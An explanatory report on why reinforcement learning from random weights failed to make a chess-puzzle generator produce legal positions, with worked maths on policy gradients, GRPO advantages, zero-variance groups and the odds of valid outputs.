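# Reinforcement learning from random weights and after supervised pretraining: why reward alone can fail to produce valid structured outputs

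## What is being compared, and what counts as a valid output?

Many machine-learning systems generate structured objects, such as computer programs, molecules, chess positions or text in a fixed format. These objects must obey the rules of their domain before their quality can be judged. A neural network can learn to produce them in two ways. In imitation training, it learns to reproduce existing examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), it generates its own objects, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

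Current language models are trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. If a scoring procedure can recognise a good output, a network could in principle skip imitation and learn by trial and error from random weights. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (Feng, Veeriah et al., 2025), a study led from Google DeepMind, tried this with a chess puzzle generator. The generator never learned to produce valid positions, although the same design worked well after imitation training.

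### Writing one token at a time

A token is the smallest unit that a generator writes. For a language model it is a word or a piece of a word; for the chess generator it is a single character. The full list of available tokens is the vocabulary. At each step the network takes in everything written so far and assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The program then draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole output $x$ made of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ is therefore a product:

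$$P_\theta(x) = P_\theta(x_1) \times P_\theta(x_2 \mid x_1) \times \cdots \times P_\theta(x_T \mid x_1, \dots, x_{T-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Before training, the weights are random, so the network's output probabilities are unrelated to chess, English or any other subject.

A chess position becomes a string of characters through Forsyth-Edwards Notation (FEN), which players and programs have long used to record positions. This is a position with seven pieces:

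`kbK5/pp6/1P6/8/8/8/8/R7 w - - 0 1`

The string describes the board row by row from the top, with slashes between rows. Capital letters are White's pieces, lowercase letters are Black's, and a digit gives the number of consecutive empty squares. So the top row holds a black king, a black bishop, a white king and five empty squares. The remaining fields give the side to move (here White), the castling rights, the square for a possible en passant capture and two move counters.

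Feng and colleagues used a slightly different version, which Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) devised for a chess-playing network in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. Each empty square has its own token, so every position has exactly 77 tokens: 64 for the squares and 13 for the other fields. The tokens come from a vocabulary of 31. A network with random weights can put a digit that belongs in a move counter on a square, where only a piece or a blank makes sense.

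### Valid and good are different things

The seven-piece position above is both valid and good. Feng and colleagues included it in a small hand-picked set of positions with counter-intuitive solutions. White wins by moving the rook to a6, where a black pawn can take it. If the pawn takes, White's pawn advances and gives checkmate. If Black moves the bishop instead, the rook captures on a7, which is also checkmate.

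Now swap two letters in the top row:

`kKb5/pp6/1P6/8/8/8/8/R7 w - - 0 1`

The string is still well-formed FEN, with eight squares in every row and the same seven pieces. But the two kings stand next to each other, which the rules of chess forbid. The position is therefore invalid, and it makes no sense to analyse it with a chess engine or ask whether it is a good puzzle.

The opening position of every ordinary game fails in a different way:

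`rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 0 1`

It breaks no rule. As a puzzle it is worthless, since White has twenty possible moves and none of them wins.

A valid output obeys the rules of its domain, whether or not anyone would want it. Quality is an additional requirement and is usually much harder to meet. Feng and colleagues counted a chess position as a puzzle only if it had a single clearly best move and that move was counter-intuitive, which they judged mainly by how deep a chess engine had to search to find it. Of a million positions from ordinary online games, all were legal but only 0.03% were puzzles. After imitation training on a collection of puzzles, their generator produced legal positions 99.07% of the time but puzzles only 0.22% of the time.

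Validity and correctness are also separate for text, although the rules for validity are milder. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training a language model on mathematics and programming problems with two equally weighted rewards. One was for a correct answer, and the other was for following a format, in particular for placing the reasoning between designated opening and closing tags, so a wrong answer could still earn the format reward.

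### Learning from examples

Imitation training shows the network an existing object and asks, at each position, how much probability it gave to the token that really came next. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines the next-token loss as an average over the training examples. With $N$ examples it comes to

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{t=1}^{T_n} \log p_{n,t}$$

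where $T_n$ is the number of tokens in example $n$, and $p_{n,t}$ is the probability that the network, shown the tokens before position $t$, gave to the token that really stands there. Training changes the weights to make this number smaller. If a chess generator spreads its probability evenly over all 31 tokens, the loss is $\log 31 \approx 3.43$ per token, or about 264 for a whole position. If it gives the correct token a probability of 90%, the loss for that token falls to about 0.11.

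Every token of every example contributes to this loss, so a single chess position provides 77 small corrections. These corrections do not depend on what the network would have written itself, so even a network that outputs pure noise is given the correct token for each place in the sequence, starting with the first example.

### Learning from scores

In reinforcement learning, a model that chooses actions is called a policy. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) defines an action in text generation as the choice of the next token, and the state as everything written so far, including any question the user asked. The policy, written $\pi_\theta$, is therefore the network's next-token probabilities.

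The reward is a number that rates the output. An outcome reward is given only when the output is complete. Feng and colleagues used one because a partial chess position cannot be judged. They gave a score of 1 to a legal puzzle that met both of their criteria, 0 to any other legal position, and −2 to an illegal position. The alternative is to score intermediate steps as well, as some work on mathematical reasoning does.

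The aim is to maximise the expected reward $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)$, summed over all possible outputs $y$. No one can compute that sum, since the number of possible outputs is astronomical. A short piece of algebra gets round the difficulty. Because $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient of $J$, meaning the direction in which to change the weights, is itself an average over outputs that the policy produces, and a sample can estimate an average. With an outcome reward, and with $\mathbb{E}$ denoting an average over the policy's outputs, the result is

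$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta} \left[ \big(R(y) - b\big) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) \right]$$

This is the policy gradient. In each training step, the policy generates a batch of outputs and the scoring procedure rates each one. The update then shifts the weights to raise the probability of every token in the outputs that scored above $b$ and lower it in those that scored below. The reward function can be anything that returns a number, including a chess engine, because the formula doesn't use its derivative.

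The number $b$ is the baseline, typically an average of recent rewards. Subtracting it from the reward makes the gradient estimate less noisy. The expected gradient stays the same because probabilities sum to one, so a push of equal strength on all outputs cancels on average. The difference $R(y) - b$ is called the advantage of the output.

Both kinds of training therefore adjust the log probabilities of tokens. Imitation uses tokens from existing examples and gives each one equal weight. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates the tokens itself, and every token in an output is weighted by the same advantage. The penalty for the illegal position with the adjacent kings therefore applies to all 77 tokens, although only two are misplaced.

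Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and that later reasoning models made popular, computes the advantage by comparing outputs with one another. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

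*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, and DeepSeek later used 16. Feng and colleagues worked with a close relative that also estimates advantages from samples, so their reward makes a convenient illustration. Take a group of four positions, with a mean reward of −0.25 and a standard deviation of about 1.09:

| Position | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A puzzle | 1 | 1.25 | 1.15 |
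| Legal but dull | 0 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Legal but dull | 0 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Illegal | −2 | −1.75 | −1.61 |

The dull positions get a slightly positive advantage only because an illegal one is in the same group. If a third dull position replaces it, the rewards become 1, 0, 0 and 0. Each dull position then has an advantage of −0.58, and training pushes against it. Whether training favors a dull legal position therefore depends on the other positions in its group. In a group of four illegal positions, the rewards are all the same, and a generator with random weights is likely to produce such groups.

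One more ingredient appears in most reward training of pretrained models. The KL penalty is a charge on the policy for moving away from the probabilities of the model it started from, which goes by the name of reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The training objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

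The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. If the reference model gives two tokens 50% each and the policy has moved to 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04 and *DeepSeek-R1* only 0.001, and Lambert notes that many recent reasoning projects drop the penalty. The penalty makes sense only when the starting model is worth preserving, which is not the case for a network with random weights.

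### Two meanings of "zero"

The literature uses the word "zero" for two quite different experiments, and mixing them up makes the evidence look contradictory.

In the chess study, "Zero-RL" means that reward training started from a network with random weights, without any earlier training on chess or other data.

For language models, "zero" usually means only that reward training starts from a pretrained model without supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT is a further round of imitation on examples of a particular task or format, and it usually comes between pretraining and reward training. DeepSeek skipped it when building DeepSeek-R1-Zero, applying reward training directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model that had already gone through next-token training on a very large body of text. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) uses "zero" in the same sense and applies "zero RL training" to a range of openly available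 base models.

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, reward training raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score from 15.6% to 77.9%. The starting score reflects the model's earlier pretraining, since a network with random weights would not produce a readable sentence, let alone solve competition problems.

Descriptions of this work are often imprecise. DeepSeek's own abstract uses the phrase "pure reinforcement learning", which is accurate in that the training used no worked solutions written by people, but is easy to misread. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) says that DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from an "untrained base model", which is wrong if taken literally. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) correctly attributes the model's reasoning ability to pretraining followed by reinforcement learning.

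| Training run | Weights at the start of reward training | Imitation beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Chess "Zero-RL" | Random | None |
| Main chess run | Trained on online chess puzzles | Next-token training on about 4.4 million positions |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Next-token training on general text, no SFT |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base after SFT | Next-token training on general text, then SFT on thousands of examples |

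The term "supervised" is also used inconsistently. Many researchers call next-token training on raw text self-supervised, because the text supplies its own correct answers and nobody has to label it. Ruoss and colleagues, for instance, describe one of OpenAI's language models as self-supervised and their own networks, which learned from a chess engine's evaluations, as supervised. The chess-puzzle study says that its generators learned from the puzzle collection "without any pre-training", but later calls that same training the supervised pretraining phase. In this report, supervised pretraining means any training by imitation of existing examples that takes place before the first reward, including next-token training on raw text, no matter who or what produced the examples. By this definition, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had a great deal of supervised pretraining, and only the chess "Zero-RL" run had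 none.

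## What happened when a chess-puzzle generator was trained by reward alone?

Lichess, a free chess website, has millions of puzzles that software extracted from its users' games. Feng and colleagues estimate that only about 20,000 of the puzzles it gains each year are counter-intuitive by their definition, and they wanted a neural network that could supply more. Their NeurIPS 2025 paper is mostly about a generator that learned by imitation before it received any reward. The run without imitation is in an appendix, as one of several ablations, experiments that remove one part of a design to find out how much it mattered.

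### The generator and its data

The generator is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. It has 200 million weights in 16 layers. Its architecture and 77-token format come from the chess-playing network of Ruoss and colleagues.

The network was trained only on chess puzzles, using the roughly 4.4 million that Lichess had published by December 1, 2024. Feng and colleagues set aside 1% of the puzzles as a test set and trained on the rest for 100,000 steps of 1,024 positions each. After about 15,000 steps the loss on the test set began to rise, a sign that the network was starting to memorise its examples. They kept the version with the lowest test loss, which had trained on each puzzle only three or four times.

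### How the reward is computed

The reward uses two criteria to distinguish puzzles from other legal positions. Both use numbers from Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human player.

The first criterion is uniqueness. Stockfish evaluates each move in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and a formula turns the evaluation into a chance of winning. Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models*, rebuilt the test for a second generator and give the formula as

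$$w = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-0.00368208\,c}} - 1$$

where $c$ is the evaluation in centipawns. The result runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The best move must beat the second-best by at least 0.5 on this scale.

If the best move leaves a player ahead by a knight (300 centipawns) and every other move leaves the game level, the winning chances are 0.50 and 0, and the position just passes. If the best move instead gains a queen (900) and the second-best a rook (500), the chances are 0.93 and 0.73. The position fails because a player who misses the best move still wins easily. For positions with a forced checkmate within 15 moves, the program instead requires that no other line lead to checkmate.

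The second criterion, counter-intuitiveness, depends on how far ahead Stockfish has to look. The engine searches to a small depth first and then to greater ones. If it picks the right move at depth 2, the move is probably obvious to people as well. If it prefers other moves until depth 20, the right move looks bad until someone calculates a long way. The depth at which Stockfish first finds its final choice is the critical depth, $d$. In the version that Selkee and colleagues spell out, the score is

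$$r = 0.8 \times \frac{d}{50} - 0.1 \times \frac{v}{9}$$

where $v$ is the value of any piece that the move captures, from 1 for a pawn to 9 for a queen. The threshold is 0.1. A move that captures nothing passes if its critical depth is at least 7, while the capture of a queen needs a depth of 13.

Feng and colleagues chose the weights 0.8 and 0.1 by trying many combinations on 84 positions that they had sorted by hand into counter-intuitive and not. They then tested the resulting score on 41 new positions, using average precision, which measures how well a ranking puts the right examples first. Its average precision was 0.74, where a random order would get about 0.5. The score is therefore a rough stand-in for human judgement, and a generator can exploit the differences between the two. Legality doesn't have this problem, because a program can check the rules exactly. It was also the only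 part of the reward that applied when the generator started from random weights.

The engine searches took 15 to 30 seconds of processor time per position. The final training run scored about 28 million positions, which comes to about 175,000 processor hours.

### Imitation first, then reward

After imitation, the generator had mastered legality but not much of what makes a puzzle. These are the shares for a million positions from each source, in percent:

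| Source of positions | Legal | Unique solution | Counter-intuitive | Both (a puzzle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Lichess games | 100.00 | 4.32 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Lichess puzzles (the training data) | 100.00 | 95.25 | 2.25 | 2.14 |
| Generator after imitation | 99.07 | 23.44 | 0.93 | 0.22 |

Almost every training example had a unique solution, but fewer than a quarter of the generator's positions did, probably because uniqueness is much more fragile than legality. Moving one pawn by one square seldom makes a position illegal, but it can easily give the defender an escape or the attacker a second way to win.

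The high legality doesn't depend on using a transformer. Feng and colleagues trained three other kinds of generator on the same puzzles, including two diffusion models, which refine a whole board over many passes instead of writing it from left to right. Of the three generators' positions, 97.14% to 99.72% were legal and 0.19% to 0.40% were puzzles.

Reward training then started from the imitation-trained transformer. At those rates, 100,000 of its positions would include about 99,000 legal ones, 930 illegal ones and 220 puzzles. All three reward levels therefore occurred from the start, and the average reward was about −0.016. Training used a version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Because plain reward training made the generator repeat a single puzzle, the final design also required each rewarded puzzle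 to differ from earlier ones and included a KL penalty.

The share of puzzles rose from 0.22% to 2.5%, slightly above the 2.1% in the training data. The share of positions with a unique solution stayed at around 20%, so almost all of the gain came from counter-intuitiveness. About one in a hundred uniquely solvable positions was counter-intuitive before reward training, compared with about one in eight afterwards.

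Feng and colleagues also asked eight strong players, with Lichess ratings between 2000 and 2400, to rate ten puzzles from each of several sources from 0 to 3. The highest-scoring puzzles from the reward-trained generator averaged 2.1 for creativity, compared with 1.7 for comparable Lichess puzzles and 2.39 for puzzles from chess books. These averages are uncertain because they rest on ten puzzles per source, but they suggest that the reward measured something people value.

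Even this successful run relied on more than reward. The KL penalty kept the generator close to what it had learned from the Lichess puzzles. In one of the two main variants, the training batches also included puzzles from a set of about 100,000 that the researchers had selected from Lichess using their reward test.

### The same network from random weights

For the "Zero-RL" ablation, Feng and colleagues began reward training on the same kind of transformer with random weights. They report varying only the entropy bonus. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the available tokens. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and with 31 tokens it cannot exceed $\log 31$, or about 3.43. The bonus adds a small reward for higher entropy so that the generator keeps trying different outputs. They used bonus strengths of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01.

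At every strength, the generator failed to produce valid positions. Its reward stayed at −2, the score for an illegal position, so the experiment did not test whether it could make good puzzles.

The published curves cover 100 training steps, during which the entropy ranged from roughly 3.0 to 3.4. Even an entropy of 3.0 corresponds to choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens, so the generator's output was still close to noise at the end of the curves.

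Feng and colleagues conclude that the outcome "unequivocally demonstrates the infeasibility of this strategy". They add that supervised training gives the network a basic understanding of the rules and structures of chess, which reward training can then refine.

### How far the result reaches

The conclusion is fair if "this strategy" means the particular recipe tested. Before its first reward, 99% of the pretrained network's positions were legal, while the randomly initialized network had still not learned to produce legal positions by the end of its training curves. A plausible explanation is that every illegal position earned the same reward, so the generator had to produce a legal one by chance before the reward could guide its updates.

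However, the wording suggests the broader claim that reward training from random weights cannot work for this task at all, and there is little evidence for that.

One weakness is that the runs lasted only a hundred steps, compared with more than 5,000 in the main experiments. When Feng and colleagues applied plain reward training to the pretrained generator, the reward took several hundred steps to rise sharply. Computing time is an unlikely reason for stopping so early, since a program can reject an illegal position without a slow engine search. A longer run might well have failed too, because extra steps only help if legal positions are common enough among random strings to learn from. But we can't tell from the ablation whether it would have failed, and the paper mentions no repeat runs from other random weights.

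Varying the entropy bonus was also an odd choice. A stronger bonus pushes the probabilities towards an even spread, which makes sense when a generator has become too repetitive. This one had the opposite problem, with an entropy already near the maximum. The three runs with different bonuses are therefore closer to one attempt repeated than to three serious attempts to solve the problem.

Changing the reward or how tokens were chosen would have been more promising. Every illegal position scores −2, whether it is a sensible board with one king too many or a board covered in digits from the move counters. Partial credit could have separated them, for instance by subtracting a smaller amount for each broken rule. Action masking, which removes rule-breaking choices before the generator picks a token, could have gone further. Only 13 of the 31 tokens make sense on a square (the twelve kinds of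 piece and the blank), and a simple program can also rule out a second white king. A third possibility is a curriculum of increasingly hard tasks, which might begin with filling in the last few squares of a nearly finished board. Feng and colleagues do not report trying any of these. Each would add some outside knowledge of chess, but none would require training on millions of existing puzzles first.

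In the same study, an evolutionary search also found puzzles without a trained generator. It made random changes to existing positions and drew a new change whenever one broke the rules, which suggests that imitation may not be the only source of legal positions.

The ablation also compares only two extremes, about 4.36 million training puzzles and none. It doesn't show whether 10,000 would have been enough, or whether legal but dull positions from ordinary games would have worked as well as puzzles. It also doesn't show what the network learned from imitation. A legality rate of 99% is consistent with an "understanding" of the rules, but also with having learned which pieces tend to stand where, because boards with typical arrangements are nearly always legal.

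So the word "unequivocally" is justified only for the narrow claim that 100 steps from random weights made no progress with this all-or-nothing reward, this algorithm and this way of writing positions. Three short runs are not enough to establish the general claim that the generator needed supervised pretraining. But the ablation was only meant to justify one step in a design that worked, and it was probably enough for that.

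### A second generator, again with imitation first

A 2026 study by Selkee and colleagues, from Aalto University in Finland and Google DeepMind, could serve as a second test. Two of its five authors, Xidong Feng and Tom Zahavy, also worked on the first study. The new study's generator is a masked diffusion model with 268 million weights. It starts with every token masked and reveals them over many passes, in no fixed order. A user can therefore specify part of the board, the winning move, or themes such as "sacrifice" or "rook endgame", and the model fills in the rest.

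This model also learned from Lichess puzzles first. Selkee and colleagues then ran two versions of reward training, called v1 and v2. The table gives the results in percent. The themes column counts positions that match the requested themes and have a unique solution under a slightly stricter test.

| Stage | Legal | Unique solution | Unique and on theme | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 98.96 | 43.69 | 22.37 | 0.41 |
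| Reward run v1 | 99.76 | 38.02 | 16.40 | 0.85 |
| Reward run v2 | 99.94 | 66.15 | 42.32 | 0.23 |

The main result is that the share of positions matching their themes rose from 22.37% to 42.32% in run v2. In the same run, however, the share that met the earlier study's definition of a puzzle, by being both unique and counter-intuitive, fell from 0.41% to 0.23%. Run v1 doubled the puzzle rate, but fewer positions matched their themes.

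Selkee and colleagues attribute the difference from the first study to their reward and to the way they condition the generator on themes and moves. The reward formulas help explain the first factor. In v2, a position that passed all the filters earned $1 + 20r$, where $r$ is the counter-intuitiveness score. In v1 it earned $10r$, or zero if $r$ was negative. An easy position whose solution Stockfish finds at depth 1 without a capture has $r = 0.016$, so it earned 1.32 in v2 and 0.16 in v1. A harder position exactly at the threshold of 0.1 earned 3 in v2 and 1 in v1. The easy position therefore earned almost half as much as the harder one in v2, but less than a sixth as much in v1. Since easy positions are far more common, the v2 reward encouraged the generator to produce more of them. The runs also differed in other ways, including the choice of themes and the strength of the KL penalty,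 so the reward formula may not fully explain the difference.

Both runs began from the imitation-trained model, and Selkee and colleagues report no run without imitation. Their study therefore adds no evidence about training from random weights. The only evidence for the chess "Zero-RL" result is still the one ablation in the first study.

The second study also gave every illegal position a reward of −2, but its generator had a better starting point. In run v2, the early improvement in reward came mainly from legality, and the share of illegal positions fell from 1.04% to 0.06%. Because illegal positions were rare, they scored far below the batch average, and training could make them less likely. The generator with random weights averaged −2, so its illegal positions scored no lower than average.

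## Why does a reward on finished outputs teach a random generator so little?

As long as every position is illegal and scores −2, a policy gradient has almost no differences in reward to learn from. How long a legal position takes to appear depends on its probability, which we can calculate exactly for simple formats.

### An update when every reward is the same

When every position in a group is illegal and gets the same reward, each reward equals the group mean, so the numerator of the GRPO advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, which makes the formula 0/0, so the advantage is usually set to zero by convention. *ExTra* (2026) proves that if all rewards in a group are equal, the reward part of the objective does not depend on the weights and its gradient is exactly zero. This holds whether the shared reward is −2 or +1. If the training uses a KL penalty, only that penalty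 still acts on the weights.

Feng and colleagues used a related algorithm without a critic (a second network that predicts rewards). In such methods, the baseline may be the mean reward of the batch, the mean reward of the other samples, or the reward of the model's most likely output. When every output is illegal, all of these equal −2 and the advantage is again zero. The entropy bonus is then the only training signal, and it pushes the generator back towards noise.

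REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, can run without a baseline. If $G$ outputs all earn the reward $c$, its update is

$$\hat g = \frac{c}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i)$$

This is not zero. With $c = -2$ it lowers the probability of whatever the policy happened to write. But averaged over everything the policy could have written, these pushes cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

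So the weights do move, but at random.

The cancellation is exact only when the average includes the valid outputs. Let $p$ be the probability that an output is valid. Averaged over the invalid outputs alone, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$ equals $-\nabla_\theta p/(1-p)$, so a fixed penalty on failures pushes the policy, on average, towards valid outputs. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this effect to train Qwen3.5-9B, a pretrained language model, on grade-school word problems with only four sampled answers per question. Ordinary group comparison raised the model's accuracy from 25.5% to 28.4%. When every correct answer scored +1 and every wrong one −1, regardless of the other answers in the group, accuracy reached 73.8%.

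This trick isn't enough for a generator with random weights, because the average update is proportional to $\nabla_\theta p$, which is tiny when $p$ is tiny, while the noise in each update stays just as large. Averaging over $n$ samples reduces the noise only by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so detecting an average update $p$ times the size of the noise takes on the order of $1/p^2$ samples. Getting a single success takes only about $1/p$ samples.

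### How the signal depends on the chance of success

The chance that at least one of $G$ independent samples succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^G \approx Gp \quad \text{when } Gp \text{ is small}$$

and the average number of samples until the first success is $1/p$. A group also carries no signal if all of its samples succeed, so the full probability of a group without a gradient is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) defines a threshold for $p$ below which most groups are of this kind. Solving for it gives about 4.2% for groups of 16 and 1.1% for groups of 64.

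Such groups are common even with capable models. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that all the rewards were identical in 9,922 of 16,882 training steps (58.8%) of a GRPO run on competition mathematics with eight answers per question. Nie and colleagues found identical rewards in 69% of the groups in one of their runs, which used four answers per question. Every answer was wrong in 55% of the groups and right in 14.5%.

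Those runs still had mixed groups to learn from because questions differ in difficulty. Some are impossible for the model and some are trivial, and the gradient comes from those in between. A chess generator with random weights takes no prompts. It faces the same task every time, with the same tiny $p$, so it has no easier questions to start from.

Larger groups help when $p$ is moderate. In the experiment by Nie and colleagues, ordinary group comparison with eight answers instead of four reached 81.7%, not far below the 85.8% reached with fixed scores. But the chance that a group contains a success grows at most in proportion to its size $G$. If $p$ is $10^{-20}$, increasing the group from 16 samples to 16,000 raises that chance to only about $10^{-16}$.

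The gradient itself also shrinks with $p$. Suppose that an output earns 1 if it is valid and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is then simply $p$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta p = p \times \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \,\big|\, y \text{ is valid}\big]$$

The second factor is what imitation training would use if its examples were valid outputs sampled from the policy. Both methods would therefore update the weights in the same direction, but reward training multiplies the update by $p$, which hardly matters for a generator that succeeds half the time.

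### Balanced brackets

A string of brackets is balanced if every closing bracket matches an earlier opening one. `(()())` is balanced and `())(()` is not. The number of balanced strings with 20 pairs is a Catalan number:

$$C_{20} = \frac{1}{21}\binom{40}{20} = 6{,}564{,}120{,}420$$

If the vocabulary consists of the two brackets, there are $2^{40} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{12}$ strings of length 40, and a uniform draw is balanced with probability

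$$p = \frac{C_{20}}{2^{40}} \approx 0.00597$$

About 0.6% of random strings, or one in 168, are balanced. A group of 64 contains at least one balanced string 32% of the time, so a network that starts from random weights would generate some within the first few updates.

Now give the generator the 31 tokens of the chess vocabulary's size, of which only the two brackets are allowed. The number of balanced strings is unchanged, but there are now $31^{40} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{59}$ strings in total:

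$$p = \frac{6.56 \times 10^9}{4.51 \times 10^{59}} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-50}$$

At a billion strings per second, the average wait for a success would be about $2 \times 10^{33}$ years. The rule for matching brackets, which seems to be the difficult part of the task, reduces the chance of success by a factor of only 168. The rest of the reduction comes from the 29 useless tokens, which the generator has to avoid 40 times in a row.

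Increasing the length therefore lowers the chance far more with 31 possible symbols than with two. Doubling the string to 80 symbols lowers the chance from 0.60% to 0.22% with two possible symbols. With 31, it falls to about $10^{-98}$.

### A chess board

Of the 31 tokens, 13 are permitted on a square, including the full stop that Ruoss and colleagues write for an empty one. Suppose that each of the 64 squares gets a token uniformly at random, and ask only that every token be permitted and that each side have exactly one king. The white king can stand on 64 squares and the black king on 63. The other 62 squares can hold any of the 11 remaining symbols:

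$$p = \frac{64 \times 63 \times 11^{62}}{31^{64}} \approx 5.3 \times 10^{-28}$$

This probability is again the product of two others. The chance that all 64 squares hold permitted symbols is $(13/31)^{64} \approx 7 \times 10^{-25}$. If they do, the chance that each side has exactly one king is about 1 in 1,300.

Real positions must satisfy much more than this. The kings may not stand next to each other, pawns may not stand on the first or last row, and the 13 tokens for the other fields must also make sense. Given one king per side, uniform sampling puts an average of about 58 pieces on the 64 squares, while no game of chess has more than 32. Requiring at most 32 pieces lowers the probability to about $7 \times 10^{-45}$. Removing the 18 wrong tokens in advance would therefore help enormously, but uniform sampling would still not produce ordinary-looking positions.

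| Target | Chance per sample | Chance of any success in 64 samples | Average wait (samples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle, from the imitation-trained chess generator | 0.22% | 13% | 455 |
| Balanced brackets, 2 symbols | 0.60% | 32% | 168 |
| Chess board (symbols and kings only), uniform | $5.3 \times 10^{-28}$ | $3.4 \times 10^{-26}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{27}$ |
| Balanced brackets, 31 symbols | $1.5 \times 10^{-50}$ | $9.3 \times 10^{-49}$ | $6.9 \times 10^{49}$ |

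The main chess run scored about 28 million positions. If all of them had been drawn uniformly at random, the expected number to pass even this lenient test would have been $1.5 \times 10^{-20}$. So if the untrained generator samples anything like uniformly, extending the short ablation from 100 steps to 5,000 would have made no difference.

### Is an untrained network really uniform?

Untrained transformers favour some tokens over others. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed random token sequences to untrained transformers and recorded which token each network ranked first. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each token would rank first for 0.002% of inputs if the choices were spread evenly. In networks of the GPT-2 type, a single token ranked first for between 2.6% and 10.2% of inputs. Which token it was depended on the random weights, and the effect was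 stronger in the larger network and for longer inputs.

In a smaller test on LLaMA-type networks, the favourite token ranked first for at most 0.09% of inputs. The chess network is probably closer to this case, since it shares LLaMA's activation function, and Li and colleagues trace much of the bias to activation functions. They also measured only how often a token ranked first, which differs from how often the network would produce it when sampling, because a token can rank first repeatedly with a probability barely above the others.

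Such a bias is unrelated to chess, so it is as likely to favour a useless digit as a piece. Even if it happened to raise the combined probability of the 13 permitted symbols from 42% to 60%, spread evenly among them, the chance of passing the test for symbols and kings would still be only about $5 \times 10^{-18}$, ten billion times higher than before.

In the chess runs from random weights, entropy stayed near its maximum, so the network had no strong preference for any one token. This rules out the most helpful bias it could have had by chance, a strong preference for the full stop. Ruoss and colleagues use the full stop for empty squares and as padding in the other fields, and an almost empty board with two kings breaks few rules. Other helpful biases remain possible, so the uniform figure is a reference point rather than a measurement of that network.

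### The reward surface is flat

The difficulty so far is that the generator doesn't produce a success by chance, which a better search method might solve. An older result suggests that slow progress has a second cause, which remains even if the learner knows the exact gradient.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a bound on the gradient of the expected reward $V$ for a given input:

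$$\|\nabla_\theta V\| \le 6\, L\, \kappa \cdot \mathrm{STD}^{2/3}$$

Here $L$ is the length of the output, $\kappa$ measures how strongly the network's raw scores respond to changes in its weights, and STD is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's outputs. If nearly all outputs earn the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, even if that reward is low. The same holds for PPO at the start of each iteration. With a reward of −2 or 0, the standard deviation is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which approaches zero as $p$ does.

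To separate the effect of a nearly flat reward from that of unlucky sampling, Razin and colleagues built tasks with few enough possible outputs to calculate the gradient exactly. They trained small networks on datasets such as MNIST (handwritten digits), giving each image several labels, some of them chosen at random, and then rewarded one particular label per image. If that label was among those used in the first stage, reward training easily taught the network to choose it. If not, the network gave the label almost no probability, and reward training made little progress in a reasonable time, even with the exact gradient. Imitation training quickly taught the network the right label in both cases.

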